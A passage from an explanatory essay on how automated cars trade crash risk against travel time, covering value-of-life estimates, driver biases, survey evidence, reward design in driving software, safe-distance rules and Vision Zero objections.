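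Most drivers also think they are safer than others. In surveys from several countries in the 1970s, 75 to 90 per cent rated themselves better than average. A majority can be better than the mean if a few drivers are very bad, but no more than half can be better than the median driver, so many of these people were wrong. Someone who makes thousands of trips without a crash gets steady evidence that their usual speed is safe, and the crashes they hear about happen to other people.

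The same driver can make both kinds of error. Peer cites work by Svenson that linked the time-saving bias to underestimating how much braking distance and crash risk rise with speed. Such a driver overrates the benefit of going faster on a fast road and underrates the danger, and both mistakes lead to higher speeds.

Drivers have much less reason to count the risk to other people. Van Benthem treats a death in a single-vehicle crash as the driver's own cost if the victim was in the car, and a pedestrian's death as entirely external. In a crash between several vehicles, he assigns each driver an equal share. About 52 per cent of fatal highway crashes involved one vehicle. In the rest, at least half of the cost of a driver's decision falls on someone else, so the external share on highways is about a quarter or more. Police records also miss some cases where another vehicle provoked the crash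 and drove off, which would raise the external share further.

*Social values behind the wheel* examined how drivers' concern for others related to their self-reported speeding in the West Midlands of England, Athens and Valencia. In the West Midlands, more public-spirited drivers responded more to traffic conditions and road design when choosing a speed. The pattern was different in Athens and weaker in Valencia, so a developer could not assume that ordinary driving consistently takes other people into account.

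Together, these errors can have a large effect. With the official VSL, the selfish traveller in the worked example drives at 101 km/h, and the time-saving bias at full strength would raise that to 117 km/h. An analyst who saw a car travelling at 117 km/h and assumed that its driver counted everyone's risk and judged time correctly would infer a VSL of only $3.4 million. That is 154,000 hours per expected death, which is lower than the 212,000 derived from the American speed limits.

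Errors and selfishness could therefore explain the gap between behaviour and official values, even if people value their lives as much as the official values assume. The example does not prove this, because a driver who makes no mistakes and has a VSL of $3.4 million might also drive at 117 km/h, and speed alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Software that learns to drive from recordings of people would copy the 117 km/h in either case.

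*Why are highway speed limits really justified?* counts harm to others and the time-saving bias as reasons for a speed limit. It adds that fuel tax already offsets some excess speed by making fast driving more expensive.

### What people say about safety and time

Researchers can use surveys to ask about everyone's risk, and the answers need not depend on how well people drive. In *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, the choices of 8,002 people in four European countries implied values of €6.2 million for preventing a death, €950,000 for preventing a serious injury and €16.10 for saving an hour of travel. The researchers checked for people who answered inconsistently or always chose by one feature, such as the lowest risk. Dividing the value of preventing a death by the value of an hour gives 385,000 hours per expected death, and a best speed of 97 km/h in the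 worked example. These respondents placed nearly twice as much weight on safety as the American states did in 1987, but less than the US government does now.

The comparison mixes data from different continents and decades, so it cannot isolate the effect of asking people instead of watching them. It has the advantage that both values come from the same respondents.

In surveys about automated cars, people demand far more safety. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. They calculated the risks at which the two kinds of vehicle were equally acceptable. People would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower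 than today's.

An automated car that was exactly as safe as a human driver at the same speed would have to slow from 88 km/h to about 60 to become four to five times as safe, and to 28 km/h to become a hundred times as safe. A car that already had a fifth of the human risk at 88 km/h would meet the four-to-five-times standard without slowing down. But it would fail that standard at 122 km/h, the speed the earlier calculation gave for it, because its death rate there is only 28 per cent below a human driver's. People who want a much safer car are in effect refusing to give up most of the safety improvement to travel faster.

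However, nobody told these respondents how many minutes the extra safety would add to their trips, so their answers do not show how much extra travel time they would accept for a given reduction in risk. A person who wants a car to be a hundred times as safe may still refuse to cross the country at 28 km/h.

Some of the demand for safety comes from the same overconfidence that affects driving. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants and attributed the high standards people set for automated cars partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they are much safer than other drivers will expect a car that only matches the average to be less safe than driving themselves. Overconfidence thus leads people to accept too much risk when they drive and tolerate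 very little when a machine does, so neither the speed they choose nor the answers they give accurately measure how much they value safety.

People's answers also depend on whether they are thinking as citizens or as customers. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In one, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. On a scale of 0 to 100, respondents' median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise total deaths.

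The percentages come from crash dilemmas in which someone was certain to die, so they do not apply to choosing a speed, but the conflict between roles still does. A resident may want every car on their street to drive at 30 km/h and still, as a passenger, choose the taxi company that drives at 50. A fleet that followed its customers' purchases would satisfy this person as a passenger but not as a resident.

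### How people want to be driven

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), people generally preferred an automated car to drive more defensively than they did. Fifteen people first drove in a simulator, and later sat in it as passengers while the car drove in several styles, including their own. They tended to choose the style they believed was theirs, but they had driven more aggressively than that.

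The study had 15 participants and used a simulator that could not hurt anyone, so it is weak evidence of how much gentler a real car should be. The more interesting finding is that participants misjudged their own driving. If people think they leave longer gaps than they do, their behaviour differs from their idea of good driving, and a car that copied their behaviour would disappoint them. Comfort may also explain part of the preference for a gentler car, because a passenger, unlike a driver, does not know when the car is about to brake.

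Robotaxi companies are well placed to gather better evidence because their passengers take real trips and pay real fares. A company could offer some passengers a gentler ride that takes two minutes longer, at different discounts, and see who accepts. If half of those offered no discount chose it, the median passenger would value the gentler ride at two minutes of travel time or more, or at least about 73 cents at USDOT's average rate. The experiment wouldn't show what pedestrians want, and the company would still have to separate comfort from safety, for instance by telling some passengers how the two rides differ in crash risk.

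### Caring about other people's safety

Researchers can survey people about what they would pay for someone else's safety, but it is not obvious that the answers should count. Andersson and Lindberg, in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, distinguish people who respect the preferences of those they care about from paternalists, who care about others but ignore their preferences.

Suppose Anna would pay $20 to make Ben's commute safer. If she wants Ben to have what he himself wants, she also minds the time he would lose in a slower car. When the extra safety is only just worth the delay to Ben, he is no better off, so Anna gains nothing either. Adding her $20 to the benefits would then justify slowing Ben down more than he would like. But if Anna cares only about his safety, her $20 is a real benefit to her that his own valuation leaves out.

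This matters most when a car's own passenger bears the risk, because few people would call it paternalism to protect a pedestrian from someone else's car. A survey for driving software would therefore do better to ask separately about risks to passengers and to other road users. It would also need careful wording, since people may value a safety device for themselves differently from a public measure that protects everyone.

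### Which preferences should count

The choice of evidence makes a considerable difference to the speed of the car in the worked example.

| Source of the exchange rate | Hours per expected death | Best speed | Deaths per km, relative to official US values |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that raised the limit in 1987 | 212,000 at most | 109 km/h or more | 2.4 times or more |
| Four-country survey | 385,000 | 97 km/h | 1.5 times |
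| Official US values | 628,000 | 88 km/h | Same |

People who favour relying on behaviour point out that a driver who goes too fast pays for the fuel and may be killed, while a survey respondent who demands a hundredfold improvement loses nothing by it. Drivers also know things that a questionnaire leaves out, such as how tired they are and how much being late would matter. On this view, an economist who overrules millions of people's daily choices needs strong evidence that those choices are wrong. A developer who agreed would set the car at 109 km/h or above, or let passengers choose their own speed.

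The evidence that drivers misjudge time is fairly strong, because simple arithmetic shows the mistake. The evidence is weaker for risk, because researchers rarely know what drivers believe. The argument from real stakes applies only to the stakes the driver bears, and a driver who passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h on a city street faces little personal danger.

For that reason, others prefer to rely on what people say. Surveys can ask about the risk to pedestrians, and they can include people whose preferences don't show up in driving speeds, such as children, many elderly people and anyone too poor to own a car. A developer who used the four-country survey would choose 97 km/h. Surveys still have their usual faults, and the safety-demand studies show how extreme answers can become when a question leaves out what people would give up for more safety.

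A compromise is to ask people after giving them the facts. A researcher could tell respondents that driving 10 km at 110 km/h instead of 100 saves 33 seconds and adds a one-in-29-million chance that someone will die. Respondents who accept that exchange value an expected death at less than about 260,000 hours of travel time. They could then learn who would bear the risk, discuss it and answer again. Peer and Gamliel (2013), in *Pace yourself*, trace the time-saving bias to people's failure to see that each further increase in speed saves less time. They found that judgements improved when people saw pace, in minutes per kilometre, instead of speed, so at least part of the error is easy to correct.

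Using informed preferences requires someone to decide which facts to present. The same risk sounds negligible when described as one in 29 million, but not when described as 35 deaths a year among a billion such trips. An analyst who instead relies on drivers' behaviour and corrects for their errors has to assume how large those errors are, and the 117 km/h example shows that these assumptions can change the VSL fourfold.

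Finally, some people hold that neither behaviour nor surveys should determine how much risk a car imposes on others. They argue that a pedestrian does not consent to a risk just because most drivers take it or most survey respondents say they would. On this view, the public would set a limit on the risk to other road users, and passengers' preferences would matter only below that limit. If the limit were the risk from a human driver at 80 km/h, a human-driven car could go no faster than 80, while an automated car with a fifth of the human risk at the same speed could go up to 120. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and people who reject trading safety for time would want to base it on something other than that trade-off.

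Informed statements are the best basis for a developer who does accept the trade, with behaviour as a check on whether people mean what they say. The errors found in drivers on fast roads mostly make them drive faster, so the 212,000 hours implied by American speed limits is more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of considered preferences. The four-country survey and the official US values give an exchange rate of between 385,000 and 628,000 hours, which corresponds to 88 to 97 km/h on the example road. Passengers could reasonably choose within that range when the risk is mostly their own. Beside parked vans, the child bears most of the risk, so a passenger in a hurry has no comparable claim to choose the faster speed.

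## How the trade-off is written into driving software

A developer who has settled on an exchange rate, such as 628,000 hours per expected death, has to build it into the car. The most direct method is to assign every outcome of a trip a penalty in the same unit and have the software drive in the way that gives the lowest total. A developer can also cap the risk and minimise travel time below the cap, rank safety rules above everything else, or train the software on human driving. All of these methods imply an exchange rate between risk and time.

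### Adding everything up in one currency

A weighted sum gives each outcome a number of points:

cost of a trip = a × seconds of travel + b × expected deaths

The ratio b/a is the number of seconds of travel time that the software treats as equal to one death. To match the official US values, it has to be 2.26 billion. A full objective also needs weights for injuries, fuel, comfort and traffic law.

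Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest using money as the common unit. The objective would be the expected change in net profit for everyone a trip affects, with willingness to pay used where there is no market price. Governments already publish a value of a statistical life (VSL) for deaths, but other outcomes are harder to price. A partly completed trip is one example. If a car earns points in proportion to the distance it covers, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the cancellations. Penalties for breaking the law are also hard to price because they include fines, hours in court and time in prison.

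Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system whose objective was expressed in money. *Optimizing the safety-efficiency balancing of automated vehicle car-following* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a very similar objective for the single task of following another car. Their method sets the gap to the car ahead by weighing the probability, severity and monetary cost of a crash against the value of the time lost by arriving later. The calculation can count either the car's own delay alone or the delay to all traffic.

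Whether the software counts delay to the cars behind makes a large difference. Following the car ahead by one more second costs a single passenger 0.6 cents at USDOT's average value of time, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than one death in 2.3 billion trips. If 20 cars behind, each carrying one person, also arrive a second later, the total cost is 12.7 cents, and the longer gap has to prevent more than one death in 108 million trips.

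Liu and colleagues note that their method fits the Hand rule, an American legal test of negligence that requires people to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm to others multiplied by the size of the harm. A company could therefore use the same calculation to choose a following distance and to defend it in court.

Goodall proposes that software manage risk in driving generally by adding up penalties, as in the Google patent about a car stuck behind a truck. The patent's table gives 6.5 points for four possible collisions and 1.5 for lost sensor information. If the car is due to turn right at the light, changing lanes adds another 50 points because it would interfere with the turn.

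Plausible-looking numbers in such a table can easily imply an absurd price, even when the table is only an illustration. Hitting a pedestrian has 2,000 times the magnitude of missing the turn. If missing the turn delays one passenger by two minutes, worth 73 cents, the table implies a price of about $1,450 for hitting a pedestrian.

Goodall sees this openness as an advantage, because investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and developers can correct the magnitudes. The method also produces a decision in every case, whereas a car that follows fixed rules may be left without one when the rules conflict. But it depends on good estimates of probability, which the software has to make in a fraction of a second.

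### Objectives that rewarded crashing

Many researchers train driving software by *reinforcement learning*, where it tries different actions, mostly in a simulator, and learns to do whatever earns the most points. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used this method and examined ten of their scoring rules in detail. For nine of the ten, the researchers could estimate the points for three kinds of trip: arriving safely, crashing halfway, and staying parked.

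Suppose that arriving earns 1 point, crashing costs 10 and staying parked earns nothing. Let p be the share of trips that end in safe arrival. Driving scores the same as staying parked when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 0

This gives p = 10/11, or ten arrivals per crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 10 × 10 + 5 = 105 km per collision. A car that crashes once every 110 km would score better by driving than by staying parked. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have an injury crash about once every 427,000 km. For driving to score better than parking only when the car has injury crashes less often than those drivers, the penalty for an injury crash would have to be about 43,000 points instead of 10.

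Seven of the nine objectives failed a much easier test, because they gave more points for crashing halfway than for staying parked. One of them was published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Knox and colleagues estimated that it gave 1,003 points for completing a 1 km trip, 501 for crashing halfway and none for never leaving. The car earned a point for each metre, and the penalty for total collision damage was 0.00002 points, so the car mainly lost the points it could have earned on the rest of the route.

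The other two objectives gave more points for staying parked than for crashing, but one scored driving as highly as staying parked even with a collision every 0.11 km, and the other did so with a collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 2,000 km, and none of the nine objectives required safer driving than that.

The objective that broke even at 1.02 km came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system. It penalised each second of travel by 1 point, and its collision penalty rose with the square of speed, reaching 100,500 points at 36 km/h. Hitting a pedestrian at that speed was therefore penalised as much as 28 hours of travel. On the German injury curve, about 2.5 per cent of adults hit at 36 km/h die. Even if death were the only harm, the objective would equate one expected death with about 1,100 hours of travel, or a VSL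 of $24,000.

These were research systems, and one was for a racing video game. Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, although they expect that other assumptions would not change the overall result. The researchers they reviewed also set low penalties for a practical reason, to stop the software from learning to stay parked. But all eight groups that described how they chose their objective adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, and none started from an acceptable level of risk.

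### Reward design since then

The objectives in that review date from 2017 to 2020, and research objectives now contain more terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for following too closely, being about to collide and steering jerkily. It also lists a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a car would receive even while parked.

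The weights are still often tuned by hand. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "empirical fine-tuning" to set separate objectives for fast and comfortable rides, with a collision penalty large enough to outweigh everything else. The corrective part of the objective in *CRAFT* (2026) subtracts 5 points for a collision and 2 for running a red light, so two collisions carry the same penalty as running five red lights.

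*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes off 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those figures alone, a car that hit five pedestrians for every three arrivals would score zero. Rewards for speed and progress would let it hit even more before its score turned negative. But methods for safe reinforcement learning often limit risk separately from the reward, so these points may not determine how the trained car drives.

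Robotaxi companies generally keep their objectives private, and research papers are a poor guide to them. A car that closely followed some of the published objectives could not have Waymo's crash record.

### Least time under a risk ceiling

Instead of pricing risk, a developer can set a maximum and tell the car to travel as fast as it can without exceeding it. This seems to avoid putting a value on life, but the ceiling contains a price. Let T be the hours needed to travel a kilometre at speed v, and R the expected deaths per kilometre. The car minimises T while keeping R at or below R_max. The standard method for such problems is to minimise

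T + λ × (R − R_max)

The number λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. At the best speed, a tiny change in v has no effect on this sum, so

λ = −(change in T) / (change in R)

λ is the number of hours the car would save for each additional expected death if the developer raised the ceiling on risk slightly. Multiplying λ by the VTT gives the implied price of risk. In the earlier example, where deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, λ equals 1/(4Rv).

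| Ceiling, deaths per billion km | Fastest speed allowed | λ, hours per expected death | Implied price of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 km/h | 4.3 million | $93m |
| 3.1 | 80 km/h | 1.02 million | $22m |
| 4.5 | 88 km/h | 630,000 | $13.8m |
| 7.5 | 100 km/h | 333,000 | $7.3m |

A developer who picks a ceiling of 1.0 because it is a round number is valuing a death at $93 million. This implied price also changes when the car becomes safer. If the risk falls to a fifth at every speed and the ceiling stays at 4.5, the car can go up to 132 km/h. It then causes as many deaths per kilometre as before, and the implied price drops to $9.2 million. Under a fixed ceiling, the car uses the whole safety improvement to go faster, unless a speed limit prevents it. In that case λ is zero, because raising the ceiling would save no time.

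With a separate ceiling for each manoeuvre, the time saved per extra death differs from place to place. Suppose that allowing one more death per billion passes would save 1 second per pass at one junction and 10 seconds at another. λ is then 278,000 hours per death at the first junction and 2.8 million at the second. Tightening the ceiling at the first and loosening it at the second by the same amount would save a net 9 seconds with no increase in total deaths. However, people at the second junction would bear more risk, and someone who sees the ceiling as protection for each person would object.

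In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp apply a maximum acceptable risk to each manoeuvre. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. If every available path exceeds it, the car chooses by risk alone, ignoring travel time and comfort. The paper does not give a value for the maximum. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) describes a first attempt to set one by comparing automated cars with other kinds of transport.

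Software can also find λ during training, by raising the collision penalty while the car's crash risk is above the ceiling and lowering it while the risk is below. However, in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), a method of this kind was among the worst performers, with large fluctuations and a high collision risk in dense traffic. The formula for λ assumes that the software has found the best solution, so a badly trained car can have a different λ from the one its ceiling implies.

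### Ranked rules and safe distances

A car with ranked rules compares possible paths by the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. Ranking safety above travel time gives risk infinite weight, since no time saving could justify even the slightest increase in danger. Goodall describes a problem with one such system, which puts avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If a crash with another vehicle were likely, the car might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it, rather than brake and make the collision much milder.

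Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* avoids this by giving each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. Risk below the threshold counts as zero, so the choice can depend on lower-ranked rules. In the paper's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first, keeping to the lane second, and traffic flow and comfort last. The car can carry on, slow gently, brake to a stop or move over by a metre.

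If the car carries on, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. Slowing gently raises the chance to one in a hundred, because some pedestrians take the slowing as a signal to cross. If the developer tolerates a one-in-a-thousand risk, the car carries on. Under a stricter limit, it stops, or moves over if the lane rule lets it deviate by a metre.

A limit of one in a thousand implies a very low price for an expected death. Stopping and then accelerating back to speed at 2 metres per second squared would take about 5.4 seconds longer than carrying on, which costs one passenger 3.3 cents. On the German curve, about 11.5 per cent of adults hit at 54 km/h die. Carrying on at that limit when the only alternative is to stop therefore implies a price of less than $300 per expected death. Wongpiromsarn chose the probabilities for illustration, but any threshold for a single manoeuvre needs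 the same check.

The best-known safe-distance rules are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye. They accept that no car can avoid every accident, since other drivers may hit it. Their aim is a car that never causes one. When following another vehicle, the car keeps a gap of at least

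d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is its own speed and u the speed of the vehicle in front. The car may take up to ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at rate b or harder, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. If the gap falls below d, the car brakes until it has restored the distance or stopped, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

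The formula includes no money or probabilities, but its result depends heavily on B. The table takes the other parameters from *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024): a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 metres per second squared and braking of 6. Both vehicles are 4.5 metres long and travelling at 100 km/h.

| Assumed braking of the vehicle in front | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
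|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 2,700 |
| 8 m/s² | 48 m | 1,900 |
| 20 m/s² (a racing car) | 77 m | 1,200 |

The 2024 paper assumes 8 for the vehicle in front. It uses 6 for the following car so that the gap roughly matches a German rule of thumb, which recommends half the speedometer reading in metres. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, explains that if developers assumed the vehicle in front was a racing car, the gap would always be long enough, but the following car would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. He says the assumed values set the balance between safety and usefulness.

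Assuming that the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6 adds 16 metres to the following gap at 100 km/h. On an open road, this delays a passenger by 0.58 seconds, which costs 0.35 cents. If the longer gap prevents one death in a billion trips, choosing it implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of at least $3.5 million. In heavy traffic, the same gap might add a minute to the trip as other cars cut in, and the same braking assumption would then imply a minimum VSL of $363 million, about a hundred times as much.

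Always assuming the worst case is impractical. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that allowing for worst-case variation in vehicles and roads can greatly restrict what a car using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) may do, and still cannot guarantee safety in some situations. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the values of RSS's parameters should depend on traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicle's specifications. *Parameter Discussion*, in Intel's documentation for its RSS software, describes its values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

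### Learning the weights from people

Developers who do not want to choose weights or thresholds can infer them from how people drive. Huang, Elli and colleagues, in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, set the parameters of RSS from recordings of ordinary driving. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, software searches for the objective under which the recorded driving would score best. Other developers skip the objective and train the car to imitate the recordings directly. In each case, the car copies the trade-off between crash risk and travel time that the drivers' choices imply, whether or not that trade-off is a good one.

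People can also watch pairs of drives and pick the better one. The software then fits weights to their answers, much as economists fit a VTT to choices between toll roads. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) uses a related method that gives a planned path more points the closer it is to a safe example and the further it is from a risky one.

Ratings are a poor way to learn how much weight a very small risk should get against travel time. On the example road, driving 10 km at 98 km/h instead of 88 saves 42 seconds and adds a one-in-41-million chance of a death. Someone watching both drives can see the difference in speed but not in risk. Their ratings mostly reflect how dangerous or uncomfortable a drive looks, which could lead the software to avoid sharp braking but not a smooth, fast pass beside parked vans.

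Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check a learned objective without already knowing the right one. Developers can still compare the scores it gives to crashing, arriving and staying parked, and reject it if the trade-off they imply is clearly wrong.

### Spreading risk among road users

An objective that counts only total risk treats a path that endangers one cyclist the same as a path that spreads the same risk over several people. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp designed their planner to account for who bears the risk. For each possible path, it estimates every road user's probability of a collision and multiplies this by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates harm from speed, mass, angle and point of impact, using coefficients from US crash data, and does not take age or sex into account.

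The planner then adds up several measures of risk: the average risk, the difference in risk between each pair of people, and the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely. It gives somewhat less weight to risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. It combines the total with penalties for slow travel and discomfort in a weighted sum, so the weights still determine how much delay the planner accepts to reduce risk. The researchers gave the principles equal weights in their tests and said that society should decide the final values.

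The researchers compared the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with one that minimised only the car's own risk. The highest risks to the car were similar under both planners, but the highest risks to other people were lower under the fairer one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Their advantage was less clear in the harm caused by crashes, probably because there were few crashes. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle.

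The equality cost can lead the planner to choose a path that raises one person's risk and lowers no one's. Suppose that one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 in a billion and a cyclist a risk of 9 in a billion. The average is 5 and the difference is 8, for a total of 13. A second path raises the passenger's risk to 5 and leaves the cyclist's at 9, so the average is 7 and the difference is 4, for a total of 11. If the paths are otherwise the same, the planner takes the second one because its total is lower. With two people, a developer can prevent this by giving average risk more than twice the weight of equality.

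In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and colleagues make a different criticism, that the earlier planner estimates risk only from the car's own viewpoint. A driver with the car in their blind spot, for example, is less able to predict what it will do. The new planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements. In 683 simulated scenarios, compared with a car that counted only its own risk, a car that balanced everyone's risk in this way took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A car that counted only other people's risk did worst overall, because it took on so much risk. These simulated road users did not react to the car either.

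### Why the official price is hard to train with

A developer cannot train driving software just by entering a penalty of 2.26 billion points for a death, because deaths are too rare for the software to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a car to be a thousand times safer than human drivers would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that testers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. The effect of a small difference in speed is even harder to detect. On the example road, reliably distinguishing the death rate at 88 km/h from that at 90 km/h would take about 400 billion km of driving at each speed.

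Developers therefore use more frequent events as proxies, such as near misses or moments when a safety driver takes over. They must then convert each proxy into expected deaths. If one near miss in 100,000 leads to a death, the official US values imply that avoiding a near miss is worth 6.3 hours of travel time, or $137. If the true rate is one in a million, avoiding one is worth $13.70. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near misses predict accidents well in the rare, difficult cases that matter most.

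Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 papers use proxies that describe how a car should drive instead of the harm it should avoid. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Discounting can also reduce the weight given to crash risk. Reinforcement learning usually gives later points less weight, because this makes training more stable. A typical discount factor is 0.99 per step. With ten steps a second, a crash 10 seconds ahead counts for 37 per cent of its penalty, and a crash a minute ahead counts for 0.2 per cent. One of the systems that Knox and colleagues reviewed used 0.9, which reduces the penalty for a crash five seconds ahead to half a per cent of its full value. A bonus for speed arrives immediately, so the software gives up too little speed to reduce the risk of a later crash.

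Large penalties create the opposite problem early in training. Suppose an untrained car arrives on half of its trips and crashes on the other half, and it gets 1 point for arriving and loses 43,000 for crashing. Driving then scores about −21,500 on average and staying parked scores zero, so the car stops moving and learns nothing more. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that training with collision penalties alone led to speeds near zero, and that large safety penalties often made cars overly cautious. According to *LA-RL* (2025), the usual combination of a speed reward and a collision penalty tends to produce either many crashes during training or excessive caution.

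Knox and colleagues suggest starting with software that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision penalty in stages to its proper value. Developers can also charge the car for its estimated risk at every moment instead of waiting for a crash. On the German curve, a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h has a 3.6 per cent chance of dying, so a one-in-10-million chance of hitting her at that speed costs 4.9 cents at the official VSL, the same as 8 seconds of one passenger's time. The software can learn from these charges on every trip, but any error in the estimated risk changes the charge by the same proportion.

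### Measuring the price from outside

Because of these problems, even the full list of weights would not reliably show how a finished car trades risk for time. A regulator or independent tester could instead infer the trade-off from the car's behaviour, as economists infer a VSL from a driver's speed.

1. Choose a situation in which the car can trade time for safety, such as a row of parked vans, and record its speed over many runs on a test track or in a simulator.
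2. Repeat the runs with nowhere for a pedestrian to hide. If the car does not speed up, something other than the hidden risk is setting its speed.
3. Use an independent model to estimate the chance of a death at the chosen speed, slightly below it and slightly above it.
4. Divide the time gained or lost by the change in risk to get hours per expected death, and multiply by the VTT to get a price.
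5. Repeat the test at junctions, behind other vehicles and on faster roads.

Suppose a car passes 100 metres of parked vans at 30 km/h, where the limit is 50, and the model gives one death per billion passes. Slowing to 28 km/h would take 0.86 seconds longer and lower the risk to 0.80 per billion, which is 1.19 million hours of added travel time per death prevented. The car does not slow down, so its implied price of risk is at most the value of those hours. Speeding up to 32 km/h would save 0.75 seconds and raise the risk to 1.24 per billion, which is 868,000 hours saved per additional death. The car does not speed up either, so the price is at least the value of those hours. With one passenger, the implied price of risk is between $18.9 million and $26.0 million per death.

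The accuracy of the range depends on the risk model. If the true risks are three times as high as the model's estimates, or a third as high, the price could be anywhere from $6 million to $78 million. A car that also slows down to avoid injuries will seem to put a higher price on deaths than it does. The tester should report the hours per expected death as well as the dollar price, because the value of the time depends on who is in the car and who is waiting behind it.

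Comparisons are more reliable than single figures, because an error that affects every result equally cancels out. If a car gives up ten times as much travel time to avoid the same crash risk behind other vehicles as it does beside parked vans, its developer could save both time and lives by having it drive closer to other vehicles and slower past the vans. Running the same test before and after a software update would also show whether the company had changed the trade-off, even if the speed past the vans had risen by only 2 km/h.

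## Objections to trading safety for time

A tester who works out a car's implied price of risk assumes that it is acceptable for developers to trade some safety for time. Many people disagree, and the Swedish parliament seemed to side with them in October 1997 when it adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured on the roads.

### Life and health in exchange for other benefits

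The principle behind Vision Zero is that deaths and serious injuries on the roads are never ethically acceptable. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, also quote a proposed rule for road and vehicle designers: "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society."

The policy does not require traffic to stop. The Swedish government wrote in a paper for parliament that speed limits should depend on the safety of roads and vehicles and keep crashes below "the level of violence that the human body can tolerate". Tingvall and Haworth give long-term maximum speeds on this basis, assuming well-designed cars in which everyone wears a seat belt.

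| Type of road | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h |
| Cars can hit each other from the side | 50 km/h |
| Cars can collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| Neither side nor head-on collisions can happen | 100 km/h or more |

Cars may therefore go faster where engineers have removed the worst kinds of crash. Figures in *Normalvärden och förbättringsåtgärder trafiksäkerhet*, a Swedish Transport Administration manual, support this approach. In 2010, state roads that separate opposing traffic, such as motorways, had a quarter as many deaths per kilometre driven as ordinary state roads.

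Economists reply that money and time are limited, so every safety policy gives up something. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that pursuing zero road deaths at any cost would take money from other ways of saving lives, and could raise total deaths. Travel time also takes up part of people's lives. Each year, France's 80 km/h limit added 79 to 100 million hours to journeys, or 9,000 to 11,000 years. The 216 people it saved each year would have lost about 8,600 years between them if each had 40 years left. Losing an hour of life is much worse than spending it in a slow car, so the totals are not equivalent, but the added travel time still matters.

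Economists add that refusing to state a price for saving a life only hides the price. A study by Tengs and colleagues, cited in Elvik's *The Value of Life* (2018), compared 587 life-saving measures. The cost per year of life saved ranged from below zero (a net saving) to more than $10 billion, so moving money from the most expensive measures to the cheapest would save more lives. A published price is also easier to criticise. Elvik describes British estimates for 1963 that subtracted what victims would have consumed from what they would have earned, and so put the average cost of a woman's death on the road at minus £1,120. The figure was plainly absurd, and the British analyst who reported it added an allowance for suffering and similar losses.

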